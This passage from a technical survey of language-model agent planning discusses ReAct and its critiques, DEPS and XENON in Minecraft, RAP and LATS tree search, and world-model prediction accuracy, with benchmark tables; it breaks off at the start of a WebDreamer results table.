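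Shinn and colleagues stopped testing Reflexion on WebShop after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its lessons were unhelpful. They concluded that Reflexion cannot solve tasks that require varied exploration. That conclusion may be too strong, since *DICE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that five attempts with Reflexion raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate on WebShop from 28% to 35%. Reflexion remains in use, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that combines it with ReAct and still keeps at most three lessons.

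### The objection: similar examples

The ReAct prompt for an ALFWorld task contained two solved examples of the same task type, so an agent asked to heat an egg was first shown two episodes of heating something. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argued that the agent succeeds by imitating these episodes and that the thoughts contribute little.

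They tested this by changing one feature of the examples at a time:

- **Timing.** They gathered all the thoughts at the start of each example, in general terms such as "once I find a spray bottle, I need to take it".
- **Content.** They replaced the thoughts with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. In another version, the examples included two failed commands and the reply "Nothing happens".
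- **Similarity.** They replaced 36 names of objects and places with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", or used examples of a different task type.

The final version of *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) added a comparison in which the models wrote no thoughts. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld. The GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60 because of the cost.

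| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | All thoughts first | Placebo thoughts | Synonyms in examples | Both examples from another task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 28% | 47% | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44% | 51% | 62% | 41% | 48% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | 70% | 27% | 40% | 37% | 10% | 3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43% | 57% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 7% |

GPT-4's result is the strongest evidence against ReAct. It solved 70% of the games when it wrote only commands and 27% when it also wrote thoughts, a difference far too large to be chance. Examples with failed commands raised its ReAct score to 60%, still below the 70% it reached without thoughts. So even if writing thoughts helped PaLM in 2022, it did not help every later model.

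### What the experiments establish

All three GPT models did better when the thoughts came at the start than when they came between actions, so they apparently did not need reasoning between actions. Reasoning may still help, because the opening thought contains a plan, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude 3 Opus all did better with such a plan than with no thoughts. ALFWorld also suits planning in advance, since nothing in the house changes unless the agent changes it. Bhambri and colleagues note that putting the thoughts at the start would not work in an environment that changes on its own.

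The results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that the content of the thoughts has minimal influence. The placebo didn't harm GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, but real thoughts hadn't helped those two models. In the two models that did benefit from ReAct, replacing real thoughts with the placebo lowered success by 10 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Instruct and 27 in Claude 3 Opus. Claude scored lower with the placebo than with no thoughts. With 60 games, the margin of error on a single score is about 13 points either way, so Claude's gain from ReAct could be chance, but its loss from the placebo probably isn't.

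The similarity of the examples to the task had the largest effect. With both examples from another task type, every model's success rate fell below 10%. Part of this drop may have occurred because the agent wasn't shown a command it needed. The standard ReAct prompt has only one line of instructions before the examples, so the agent learns the commands from the examples. For tasks that involved putting an object somewhere, Verma and colleagues substituted examples of examining an object under a lamp, which do not require the "put" command. In one failed episode, the agent found the pencil and went from shelf to shelf, writing that it could find no place to put it. The missing command probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the Claude models received extra instructions on how to write commands, and Claude 3 Opus still fell to 7%.

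A further test avoids most of this problem. GPT-3.5 Instruct received examples of putting one object somewhere and had to do the same with two objects, which means repeating the same commands. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Two-object tasks are harder anyway, and PaLM averaged only 24% on them with matching examples, but a model that had learned the procedure should have scored above 9%.

Whether an agent depends on its examples is a separate question from whether thoughts help it. The researchers did not test the swapped examples on an agent that wrote no thoughts, and its success might have collapsed too. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote all its thoughts before acting, the swap lowered its success from 47% to 10%. The problem therefore seems to be how these models learned from prompts, whether or not they reasoned between actions.

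Formatting also affected some scores. GPT-4o failed every ALFWorld game in every condition, including the one without thoughts, because it wrote justifications where the program required a bare command. Bhambri and colleagues held GPT-4o to the same strict format as the other models and left it out of the main ALFWorld comparison.

Their WebShop results are too low to support firm conclusions. No model exceeded 8% in any condition, compared with PaLM's 40% in 2022. They suggest the scores were low because their randomly chosen requests had less in common with the example in the prompt. But the original prompt also used a single example for 500 different requests, and the DICE experiments reached 28% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 1% in their study. A difference in the setup seems a more likely explanation.

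### Choosing better examples

DICE automatically looks for similar examples at every step. It keeps a collection of episodes the agent has already solved, and a small language model summarizes what the agent could learn from each one. DICE then compares these summaries with a summary of the current situation and puts the closest matches in the prompt. An agent whose search has just failed can then read an example of recovering from a failed search.

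On ALFWorld, this raised ReAct's success from 58% to 68%. Choosing the examples once, at the start of the task, gave only 61%. When the agent also used Reflexion, success rose from 75% to 82%. Wang and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that examples matter, but they did not remove or alter the thoughts, so they did not test the other half of the objection.

Their starting figure is also questionable, which makes the size of the improvement uncertain. They report it for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on each of the six task types it is within two points of PaLM's 2022 average. Bhambri and colleagues measured 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same method.

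### Models trained to reason

None of the models in these experiments had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Models with this training now write a reasoning trace without an example in the prompt. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) describes how training on problems with checkable answers enables these models to backtrack and revise their work, and reports that they clearly outperform standard models.

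This weakens the part of the objection about prompts. If a model doesn't copy its thoughts from two solved episodes, the episodes' similarity to the task can't explain those thoughts. Similarity could still matter if the model does well mainly on tasks that resemble its training. Testing for that requires new kinds of task, not just new prompt wording.

The doubt about the content of thoughts applies equally here. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* also raises concerns about whether the traces are authentic. A fluent trace before a correct action may have guided the action, or the model might have chosen the same action without it. The right comparisons are still those Bhambri and colleagues used, which remove the thoughts or replace them with irrelevant text and measure how often the action changes. In their experiments, GPT-3.5 Instruct followed 40% of its thoughts with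 an invalid command. Training on rewards does not automatically make thoughts guide actions, because a reward for completing the task reinforces all the text in a successful episode, including thoughts that did not contribute to it.

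## Repairing plans and ranking subgoals in Minecraft (DEPS)

DEPS, short for "Describe, Explain, Plan and Select", uses written reasoning more narrowly than ReAct does. A language model plans a whole Minecraft task before the agent moves. It writes an explanation only when a step fails, then uses that explanation to write a new plan. A separate network selects which subgoal to pursue first when several are possible.

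Wang and colleagues built DEPS to deal with two problems. The first is long chains of prerequisites. To make a stone sword, a player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine the stone, a crafting table to make the pickaxe, and wood for both, so forgetting one item blocks everything that depends on it. The second is that a correct plan can be too slow. The wool for a bed usually comes from a sheep, but if there is no sheep within three minutes' play, the agent would do better to kill a spider and make wool from its string, and the instruction "make a bed" doesn't indicate which animal is closer.

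### A failed plan and its repair

The DEPS prompt contains a worked example in which the agent has to make a stone sword:

1. The planner, a language model, writes the plan as a short program. Each line names an item, its materials and the tool. The agent is to mine three logs, make 12 planks, make four sticks, mine two blocks of cobblestone without a tool, and craft the sword.
2. The controller carries out the lines in order. It is a network trained by behavioral cloning that turns the camera image and a subgoal into game actions. The first three lines succeed and the fourth fails.
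3. The descriptor, a program that reads the game's internal data, reports which line failed and that the agent now has 10 planks and four sticks.
4. The explainer, also a language model, writes that mining cobblestone requires a wooden pickaxe.
5. The planner reads the report and the explanation, then writes a new plan that starts from the current inventory: craft a wooden pickaxe, mine the cobblestone, craft the sword.
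6. The new plan fails on its first line, because making a pickaxe requires a crafting table. After another explanation, the planner adds the table, and the third plan succeeds.

The selector has nothing to do in this example, since each step depends on the one before it.

Each explanation covers only the failure that has just occurred, so a plan with many errors needs many repairs. In a full log of the diamond task, the planner revised its plan seven times. The first plan mined two blocks of cobblestone but needed three, and a later one smelted one iron ingot but needed three. A program that added up the materials would have caught both errors before the agent acted on either plan.

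One explanation in the log falsely said that the agent had no crafting table, although the inventory listed one. The step failed because the plan's line for making a furnace did not name the table as its tool. The explanation still drew attention to the table, and the step worked once the next plan named it.

### Ranking subgoals by predicted time

The selector matters when the agent could start on any of several subgoals. These may be alternatives, such as getting meat from a sheep, a cow or a pig, or they may all be necessary but in no particular order, such as mining coal and iron ore.

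For each subgoal g, a network μ looks at the current state s and predicts the horizon, which is the number of time steps until the agent completes g. Wang and colleagues trained it on recorded play. At any moment in a recording that ends with g complete, one can count the steps that remain, and this count is the network's training target. A softmax over the negative predictions then ranks the subgoals:

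P(g | s) = exp(−μ(g, s)) / Σ exp(−μ(g′, s))

The sum runs over all the subgoals the agent could start on. Suppose the agent needs meat and the scaled predictions are 1 for the sheep, 2 for the cow and 4 for the pig. The exponentials of the negated predictions are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, which add up to 0.522. Dividing each by this total gives the sheep a probability of about 71%, the cow 26% and the pig 4%.

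Only the differences between predictions matter, so 11, 12 and 14 would give the same result. The result also depends heavily on the unit. If each unit stood for 100 game steps and the program used the raw counts of 100, 200 and 400 instead, the sheep would get almost all the probability. The published formula doesn't specify a scale.

This ranking is closely related to a discounted return. With a discount factor of 1/e (about 0.37) per unit of time, a reward of 1 that arrives after μ units is worth exp(−μ). SayCan's feasibility scores estimate a skill's chance of success, while the DEPS selector estimates how long success would take. Because the selector's training examples all end in success, it has no direct way to learn that a nearby subgoal often fails.

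A simpler selector that compares the camera image with the text of each subgoal can overlook obstacles. Wang and colleagues point out that an oak tree in plain view matches "chop a tree" well even if a canyon separates it from the agent. In tests with two, three and four parallel goals, their selector raised success by 22, 29 and 33 percentage points, respectively, over a fixed order, and it also beat two image-text models. However, it considers only the next subgoal, and going to the nearest one first can take the agent away from all the others and lengthen the whole trip.

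A later system keeps the idea of ranking but replaces predicted time with a memory of what the agent has seen. Cheng and Chen (2026), in *WISE*, give each pending subgoal this priority:

priority = 0.3 × urgency + 0.5 × relevance + 0.2 × (1 − distance)

Urgency runs from 1 for the first subgoal in the original plan to 0 for the last. Relevance is 1 if the agent remembers something that would provide the item, and 0 otherwise. Distance runs from 0 to 1, and is 1 if the agent remembers nothing useful. Say the plan is to find water, then logs, then beef, and the agent sees a cow at a distance of 0.1 before it has found any water or trees. Beef scores 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68, water 0.30 and logs 0.15, so the agent goes for the cow first. On a task of this kind, Cheng and Chen measured 77% success with reordering and 62% with a fixed order. They tested only one map, so it is unclear how much reordering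 would help on others.

### The main test

Wang and colleagues ran DEPS 30 times on each of 71 tasks, although the group sizes in their paper add up to 69. The agent started with an empty inventory in a random place and had from 2.5 to 10 minutes of game time. DEPS succeeded in 48.6% of runs on average, compared with 39.4% without the selector. The best earlier planner, Code as Policies, reached 25.8% with the same controller and language model (Codex) as DEPS. In Code as Policies, the language model writes a program that checks the inventory as it runs. Inner Monologue reached 21.6%, but with a different language model.

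The next table shows how success changed with the number of re-planning rounds. One round is a full cycle of description, explanation and new plan. The last column comes from a text version of Minecraft that keeps the recipes and mining rules but needs no controller.

| Task group | No re-planning | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | No set limit | Text version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic wooden items | 28.6% | 50.6% | 68.1% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 100% |
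| Simple tools | 37.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% | 79.2% | 79.5% | 90% |
| Hunting and food | 15.1% | 20.1% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 62.4% | 80% |
| Digging down | 15.9% | 17.4% | 48.3% | 50.7% | 53.3% | 56% |
| Equipment | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 15.2% | 29.2% | 65% |
| Complex tools | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 13.8% | 57% |
| Other iron items | 0.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 12.6% | 70% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 50% |

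Results for wooden items stopped improving by the fifth round of replanning, while almost all the improvement for iron tools came after it. This fits the diamond log, where the plan needed seven repairs. Even without a set limit, Codex's prompt had room for only seven or eight rounds.

Part of the gain may come from retrying failed steps rather than from better plans. The controller mined an oak log in only 39% of its attempts, so a new round also gives it another try at a step that failed by bad luck. A small ALFWorld experiment, with ten tasks and five runs of each, helps separate the effect of the explanations from that of re-planning. A planner that wrote a single plan succeeded in 10% of runs. Re-planning after failures raised this to 52%, and DEPS, which also explains the failures, reached 76%. Re-planning therefore accounted for 42 of the 66 points gained, and the explanations and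 accompanying descriptions for the other 24.

### Where the failures arise

DEPS succeeded in 0.59% of its ten-minute games on the diamond task. Its success rate was 50% in the text version and 60% with a controller that carried out every subgoal perfectly. Wang and colleagues concluded that the controller was the main bottleneck.

Given the controller's success rates, even a perfect plan for obtaining a diamond would usually have failed. The controller mined three pieces of iron ore in 16% of attempts and, when it already had an iron pickaxe, a diamond in 35%. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.6%, before counting any of the other steps. The rates also assume 3,000 game steps for the ore and 12,000 for the diamond, but the agent had only 12,000 for the whole task.

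But in the text version, where execution was not an issue, 30% to 50% of attempts at the iron and diamond tasks still failed, so the planner was not reliable either. These percentages may come from few attempts. The 69.57% success rate for other iron items is 16 out of 23, and the 50% for diamonds could be one out of two.

A planner can work around some of a controller's weaknesses if it has the right information about them. *MineEvolve* (2026) compares several planning methods using the same controller, STEVE-1, on 70 Minecraft tasks. Newer language models made little difference to DEPS. Its success rate on the harder tasks, from iron upwards, ranged from 9% to 12% across five planner models, the best of which was GPT-5.5. The paper's own method, also called MineEvolve, reached 40% on those tasks with GPT-5.5. It detects when the agent is moving without making progress, and it stores a remedy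 for each kind of failure, such as clearing the blocks in the way or taking another route.

*MineEvolve* also provides evidence on the value of written explanations, by varying the information from which its agent derived remedies. The agent succeeded in 27% of the harder tasks with only a report of success or failure, 30% with free-form written reflection on the whole attempt, and 37% with a structured record of the failure type, inventory changes and progress.

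### When the planner's knowledge is wrong

The quality of an explanation in DEPS depends on the language model's knowledge of the game. If the model has a recipe wrong, it can misread the failure and repeat its mistake in the next plan. *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces XENON, an agent that uses a program to correct such mistakes instead of relying on the language model.

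The agent can try to obtain an item by mining, crafting or smelting. For each item, XENON counts how often each action has succeeded and failed. When an action's failures exceed its successes by two, XENON removes it from the options in the language model's prompt. If all three actions are removed, XENON treats the item's ingredient list as wrong. It then copies ingredients from similarly named items that the agent has already obtained, and the agent tries the actions again.

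To test this, Lee and colleagues used the text version of Minecraft and changed which action produced certain items. For example, planks might come from smelting logs, which contradicts what the language model has read about the game. XENON may try crafting twice and mining twice, but after that only smelting is left. They measured the share of 67 items whose ingredients the agent had learned correctly.

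| How the agent corrects its choice of action | Normal rules | Changed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Program removes failed actions | 97% | 97% |
| Language model corrects itself | 93% | 12% |
| No correction | 84% | 12% |

Self-correction helped when the model's beliefs about the game were mostly right. When the game's rules contradicted those beliefs, it did no better than no correction, even though the prompt included the record of failures. Elimination is easy here because there are only three actions and the simulated controller never fails. With hundreds of actions, it would need many more trials.

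In the full game, XENON succeeded in 54% of runs on 67 long tasks with recipes it had learned itself, and in 79% with the correct recipes supplied. Its planner was a small open model with 7 billion parameters. An earlier agent, Optimus-1, succeeded in 34% with the same model and the correct recipes. On tasks involving redstone, a material for building circuits, XENON succeeded 75% of the time with the correct recipes but never with its own. The controller could not gather the materials for XENON's experiments, so the agent never discovered the redstone recipes.

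### A graph of prerequisites

Another way to prevent errors is to write down the prerequisites before play begins. Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025) did this for Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*. A language model reads the paper that introduced the game and part of its source code, then builds a graph of subgoals. Some links mean "and", as when a wooden sword requires both wood and a table. Others mean "or", as when either a wooden or a stone sword is enough to fight a zombie.

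During play, one language model proposes several plans of three subgoals each. A second model checks the plans against the graph, ranks them and decides whether the best one needs changes. If it does, a third model rewrites it. A policy trained by reinforcement learning carries out the plan and gets a small extra reward the first time it completes each subgoal. The graph also records how often the policy completes each subgoal it is assigned, so that the planner can favor subgoals within the policy's current ability.

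After a million training steps, the full system scored 17.6% on Crafter's combined measure of 22 achievements. Without the graph it scored 14.8%, and a single language model with all the same knowledge scored 15.4%. When the third model rewrote plans without the second model's evaluation, the system scored 13.9%. Fan and colleagues also found that rewriting every plan, including the good ones, lowered the score to 16.7%. Repeated runs differed by more than one point, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. Still, the drop without evaluation resembles Reflexion's programming results, where reflection without tests damaged correct programs.

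The method needs an accurate description of the game in advance. XENON needs much less, but has to learn from failures. After five million steps, the graph system reached 29.6%, only slightly above the next best method (27.7%) and far below human experts (50.5%).

### From diamonds to the Ender Dragon

The later stages of Minecraft are still difficult for agents that play from camera images. On a set of 67 tasks, *PhyAgentOS* (2026) reports success rates of 52% for iron tasks, 19% for diamond tasks and 6% for gold tasks. XENON's rates with learned recipes were 46%, 64% and 74% on what appears to be the same set, so either the methods or the test conditions differ greatly.

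Agents that act by writing programs have gone much further. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four agents in a random world a single objective, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. The researchers provided no planner, selector or list of subgoals made for Minecraft. Each agent wrote a short program, read the result or the error message, and wrote the next one.

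The agents themselves did much of the work that DEPS divides among its components. After a monster's fireball destroyed some dropped items, one agent posted a rule for the team, and two minutes later another posted the cause and a fix. They were slower to diagnose their main problem, which was that crystals on top of ten pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. An agent pointed this out only about 21 hours into the run, nearly eight hours after the team had opened the portal to the dragon. The agents then destroyed all ten crystals, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

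The result comes from one run on the Easy setting, so it does not show how often such a team would succeed. The agents also avoided most of the control problem that held DEPS back by using Mineflayer, a software library that gives the exact position of nearby blocks, even behind solid rock, and has a plugin that finds routes around obstacles. Faldor and colleagues note that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. They also mention two community projects that had recently defeated the dragon with more help. One gave a Claude Opus 5 agent 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, and the other used a fixed world on the Peaceful setting.

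## Searching with the language model as simulator (RAP)

A DEPS agent discovers that its plan lacks a pickaxe only when it tries to mine stone and fails. With a world model, it could find the mistake before acting. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) uses a language model as the world model. In its method, RAP ("Reasoning via Planning"), the same language model proposes actions and predicts their results, while a search algorithm compares many simulated sequences of actions and returns the best one.

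### One model with two prompts

Hao and colleagues tested RAP mainly on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle. Each state is a short list of facts about which block is on which, which blocks have nothing on top of them, and what the hand is holding.

The first prompt contains the rules, four solved problems and the current state, and the program uses it to get the probability of each possible next action. The second prompt contains the rules, examples of states before and after an action, the current state and the action under consideration. The model completes it by writing what changes. For "pick up the brown block", it should write that the hand was empty and now holds the brown block, which is no longer on the table. A program then updates the state by deleting the facts that are no longer true and adding the new ones.

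An ordinary chain-of-thought plan for this puzzle lists only the actions, not the positions of the blocks. In RAP, the model also predicts the state after each action. This makes later steps easier, because the program can present that state as the start of a shorter problem and leave out the history.

RAP receives no observations while it plans. It is therefore an open-loop planner, and any error in a predicted state stays in the plan.

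### Monte Carlo tree search

A six-step problem in this test can have as many as 5⁶, or 15,625, possible action sequences. Monte Carlo tree search explores a small part of them. It builds a tree in which each node is a state and each link is an action. For every action a in state s, it keeps Q(s, a), an estimate of the reward that will follow, and a count of visits. One iteration has four phases:

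1. Selection: starting from the initial state, the program follows the most promising action at each node until it reaches a state with nothing below it.
2. Expansion: it adds the possible actions from that state, and the language model predicts the state after each.
3. Simulation: it continues from one of the new states, each time taking the action with the highest immediate reward, until it reaches the goal or a depth limit.
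4. Back-propagation: it uses the rewards along the whole path to update Q and the visit count of each action on it.

"Most promising" in the selection phase means the highest value of a formula called UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees":

UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + w × √(ln N(s) / N(s′))

N(s) is the number of visits to the current state, and N(s′) is the number of visits to the state that action a leads to. The first term favors actions that have done well so far, and the second favors actions that the search has rarely tried. The weight w sets the balance between the two.

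After a fixed number of iterations, the program chooses one plan from the tree. Hao and colleagues found that choosing the path with the highest reward across all iterations often worked best.

### One iteration with three blocks

In Blocksworld, the reward for a step is based on two numbers. One is the log probability that the language model assigns to the action, which Hao and colleagues describe as the model's intuition. The other grows with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets, with a very large bonus if it meets all of them.

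Suppose a red, a blue and an orange block are all on the table, and the goal is to have blue on red and red on orange. Putting blue on red first is an easy mistake to make, because it meets one of the two conditions, but red is then under blue and cannot go onto orange.

The numbers below are invented. Each condition met is worth 1, and reaching the goal is worth 10. Q is the average, over past visits, of the total reward from that action onward, and w is 3. The search has already completed six iterations:

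| First action | Visits | Q | Exploration term | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up blue | 4 | 0.9 | 2.01 | 2.91 |
| Pick up red | 1 | −0.9 | 4.02 | 3.12 |
| Pick up orange | 1 | −2.0 | 4.02 | 2.02 |

Picking up the blue block has the best results so far because of the trap, but the search has already tried it four times, so it selects picking up the red block. The language model gave this action a probability of 0.3, and holding the red block meets no condition, so the reward is ln 0.3, or about −1.2.

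The program now expands the state in which the hand holds the red block. Putting red back on the table has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of −1.6. Stacking it on blue has a probability of 0.3 and a reward of −1.2. Stacking it on orange has a probability of 0.5 and meets a condition, for a reward of −0.7 + 1 = 0.3, so the simulation continues from there. Picking up blue has a probability of 0.8 and a reward of 0.8, since red is still on orange. Stacking blue on red has a probability of 0.9 and completes the goal, for a reward of 9.9.

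The path's total is −1.2 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 9.9 = 9.8. Back-propagation raises Q for picking up red from −0.9 to 4.45, the average of −0.9 and 9.8. In the next iteration, picking up red has a UCT value of 7.4, compared with 3.0 for picking up blue. The search escaped the trap because the exploration term made it retry an action that had failed once.

### The Blocksworld results

Hao and colleagues used LLaMA-33B, an open model with 33 billion parameters, on 201 problems with at most five blocks. They grouped the problems by the minimum number of actions needed to solve them.

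| Method | 2 steps (30 problems) | 4 steps (57) | 6 steps (114) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, best of 10 chains | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

The paper's main result is an average success rate of 64% for RAP, a third higher than GPT-4's. This matches the averages weighted by the number of problems in each group, which are 64% for RAP with 20 iterations and 48% for GPT-4. RAP's whole advantage comes from the shorter problems. On six-step problems, the two are nearly equal, even though RAP made 20 passes through the tree and GPT-4 wrote a single plan.

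Unlike the other methods, RAP also got a list of the valid actions in each state from a program with the rules of Blocksworld. GPT-4 had to work out from the written rules which moves were legal. The researchers didn't test a chain-of-thought planner with the same list, so the table cannot show how much of the gap comes from the search.

The list was not enough by itself, since success fell to 2% without either reward. Success was 46% with only the action's probability and 21% with only the count of goal conditions, compared with 88% with both. (Judging by the 88%, these figures seem to be for the four-step problems.) The count of goal conditions is a rule written for this puzzle. A more general reward, which came from asking the model whether its own step was good, gave 14% success when used alone.

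A program that lists the valid moves in Blocksworld can compute their effects exactly with only a few more lines of code, and a computer can check 15,625 sequences almost instantly. Blocksworld therefore doesn't need a language model as its simulator, and models trained to reason now solve such problems without added search. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a model that cannot write a plan in one attempt may still predict each action's effects well enough to find one by searching.

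### The cost of searching

A chain-of-thought plan takes one call to the model. With four valid actions per state and a depth limit of six, one RAP iteration can require the model to predict 24 states, so 20 iterations can require up to 480 predictions, plus the calls that score the actions.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation this search takes on reasoning problems in *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models*. In these problems, an action is a sub-question and a state holds the answers so far. On school mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter model, RAP made 128 calls per problem and got 82.5% right. Sampling ten ordinary chains of thought and taking the most common answer needed ten calls and got 84.5% right. On science questions, RAP took an average of 151 seconds, compared with 14 seconds for the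 sampling method.

But RAP was more accurate than the vote on problems where the ten sampled answers disagreed. Lee and colleagues' program therefore returns the most common answer if the ten mostly agree, and otherwise starts a tree search. Combining this rule with a search that merges duplicate branches and stops early raised accuracy on the mathematics problems to 86.0%, with 42 calls on average.

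They also found that the search wasted effort by exploring the same idea in different words. When the model sampled four sub-questions at a node, only about two differed in meaning. *SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) describes the same problem in agents and uses several different language models to propose actions so that the branches differ more.

### Errors along a branch

Wrong predictions build up along a branch just as wrong actions do in a long task. The actions offered as valid at each step also depend on the predicted state, so predicting the wrong position for a block can make an illegal move look legal.

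Searching can make this worse. The program looks for the highest reward, which occurs when a predicted state meets every goal condition. If the model wrongly predicts that the last block is in place, the program gives that state the full bonus. Exploring more branches gives the program more chances to find such a mistake.

RAP's success rate falls on longer problems. With a larger model, Llama-2 70B, and ten iterations, RAP solved 74% of six-step problems, 48% of eight-step problems, 17% of ten-step problems and 9% of twelve-step problems. Prediction errors may account for only part of this decline, because the number of possible action sequences also grows with length while the number of iterations stayed at ten. Chain-of-thought planning with the same model solved 2% or less at each of these lengths.

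### Searching in the real environment (LATS)

An agent can avoid prediction errors by trying each action in the environment. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) combines Monte Carlo tree search with ReAct. At each node, the agent (LATS) samples several thoughts and actions, runs the actions and stores the observations, so each node records an observed outcome rather than a predicted one.

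The language model grades a node after reading the new observation, and the program combines this grade with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action:

V(s) = λ × grade + (1 − λ) × agreement

When an attempt fails, the model writes a lesson, as in Reflexion, and the program adds it to later prompts. The next table compares the methods, all using GPT-3.5, on HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions, WebShop and HumanEval's Python problems.

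| Method | HotpotQA | WebShop | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 32% | 28% | 57% |
| ReAct, best of many attempts | 38% | 32% | not reported |
| Reflexion | 51% | 35% | 68% |
| LATS | 63% | 38% | 84% |

The comparison with repeated ReAct attempts is the most informative because it suggests that organizing the attempts as a tree improves results beyond what more attempts alone would achieve. On HotpotQA, removing the language model's grades lowered LATS's score from 63% to 37%, while removing the written lessons lowered it to 58%.

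These scores depend on feedback that a deployed agent would rarely have. On HotpotQA, LATS could make up to 50 attempts per question, and the environment reported whether each answer was correct. On WebShop, where an attempt ends with a purchase, LATS could make up to 30 attempts per request and received a score for each purchase. In a real shop, the customer would have to return the unsuitable items.

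The WebShop test also had only 50 requests, so the three-point lead over Reflexion amounts to one or two of them. LATS has a larger lead in average score, which gives credit for meeting some of the requirements, with 75.9 to Reflexion's 64.2. The DICE experiments give exactly the same WebShop success rates for ReAct and Reflexion as the LATS experiments, so they may not be an independent measurement.

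Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the agent must be able to return to earlier states. This is easy when a state is just text, since the program can restore the earlier text. Games and test websites also work if the program can reset them. But an agent cannot undo actions such as sending an email or breaking a plate, so it cannot go back and try another branch.

### How accurately language models predict changes

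An agent that cannot return to an earlier state needs to predict the results of its actions, and the accuracy of its predictions limits how far ahead it can plan. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested the accuracy of such predictions on 31 text games about everyday tasks and elementary science. GPT-4 received a complete description of a game's state and an action, usually with the game's rules, and had to write the complete next state.

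They distinguished between direct and indirect changes. If the agent turns on a sink, the sink being on is a direct result of the action. If a cup in the sink then fills with water, that is an indirect result, which follows from how the game works. At best, GPT-4 got 77.1% of the direct changes right and 49.7% of the indirect ones. When it had to predict both together, its best score on steps that changed something was 59.9%. Most errors involved arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as calculating a new temperature.

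Wang and colleagues point out that with 59.9% accuracy per step, a ten-step simulation would be fully correct less than 1% of the time. That estimate is pessimistic for planning because it assumes that every step changes something and counts a state as wrong if any detail is wrong, even one that doesn't affect the plan. Four of the researchers did the same task on a small sample from five games on which GPT-4 did especially badly, and got 80% right, compared with GPT-4's 49%. This shows that the games were predictable, but choosing games that were hard for GPT-4 makes the gap look larger than it would be across all the games.

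Newer models and further training have improved the predictions unevenly. *RLVR-World* (2025) trains a model by rewarding each correct prediction. It reports that, on the same set of games, this raised accuracy by 34.7 percentage points more than ordinary training on examples did for steps where nothing changed, but by only 8.9 points more for steps where something did, which are the steps a planner mostly needs to predict.

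*From Word to World* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ScienceWorld, a text simulator of school science experiments. Three examples in the prompt raised its accuracy from 57% to 73%. On WebShop, examples raised accuracy only to the mid-50s, because search results contain details that general knowledge can't supply. Training on recorded steps from the environment helped even fairly small models.

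By 2026, the main difficulty was predicting far ahead. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, warns that accuracy on single steps does not guarantee reliable predictions over many steps. *WMLLM* (September 2026) likewise describes language models as strong over short horizons but limited over long ones without additional structure or supervision.

### Imagining a web page before clicking (WebDreamer)

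If one-step predictions are the most reliable, an agent can look one step ahead, act, read the real result and look ahead again. Control engineers call this model predictive control. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, applied it to websites, where a click can place an order or delete an account. Their agent, WebDreamer, chooses each action as follows:

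1. GPT-4o looks at a screenshot of the page, proposes several actions and discards the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, a world model writes a short description of how the page would change. The world model can be GPT-4o itself.
3. GPT-4o grades each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages several grades.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average and reads the real page.

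In one example from a shopping site, the candidates are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. "Electronics" gets the highest average, 0.8, so the agent clicks it.

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent, which acts without looking ahead, and with a tree search on real pages. They could run the tree search only on VisualWebArena, a set of test websites they could reset.

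| Agent | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks on live sites) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks on live sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
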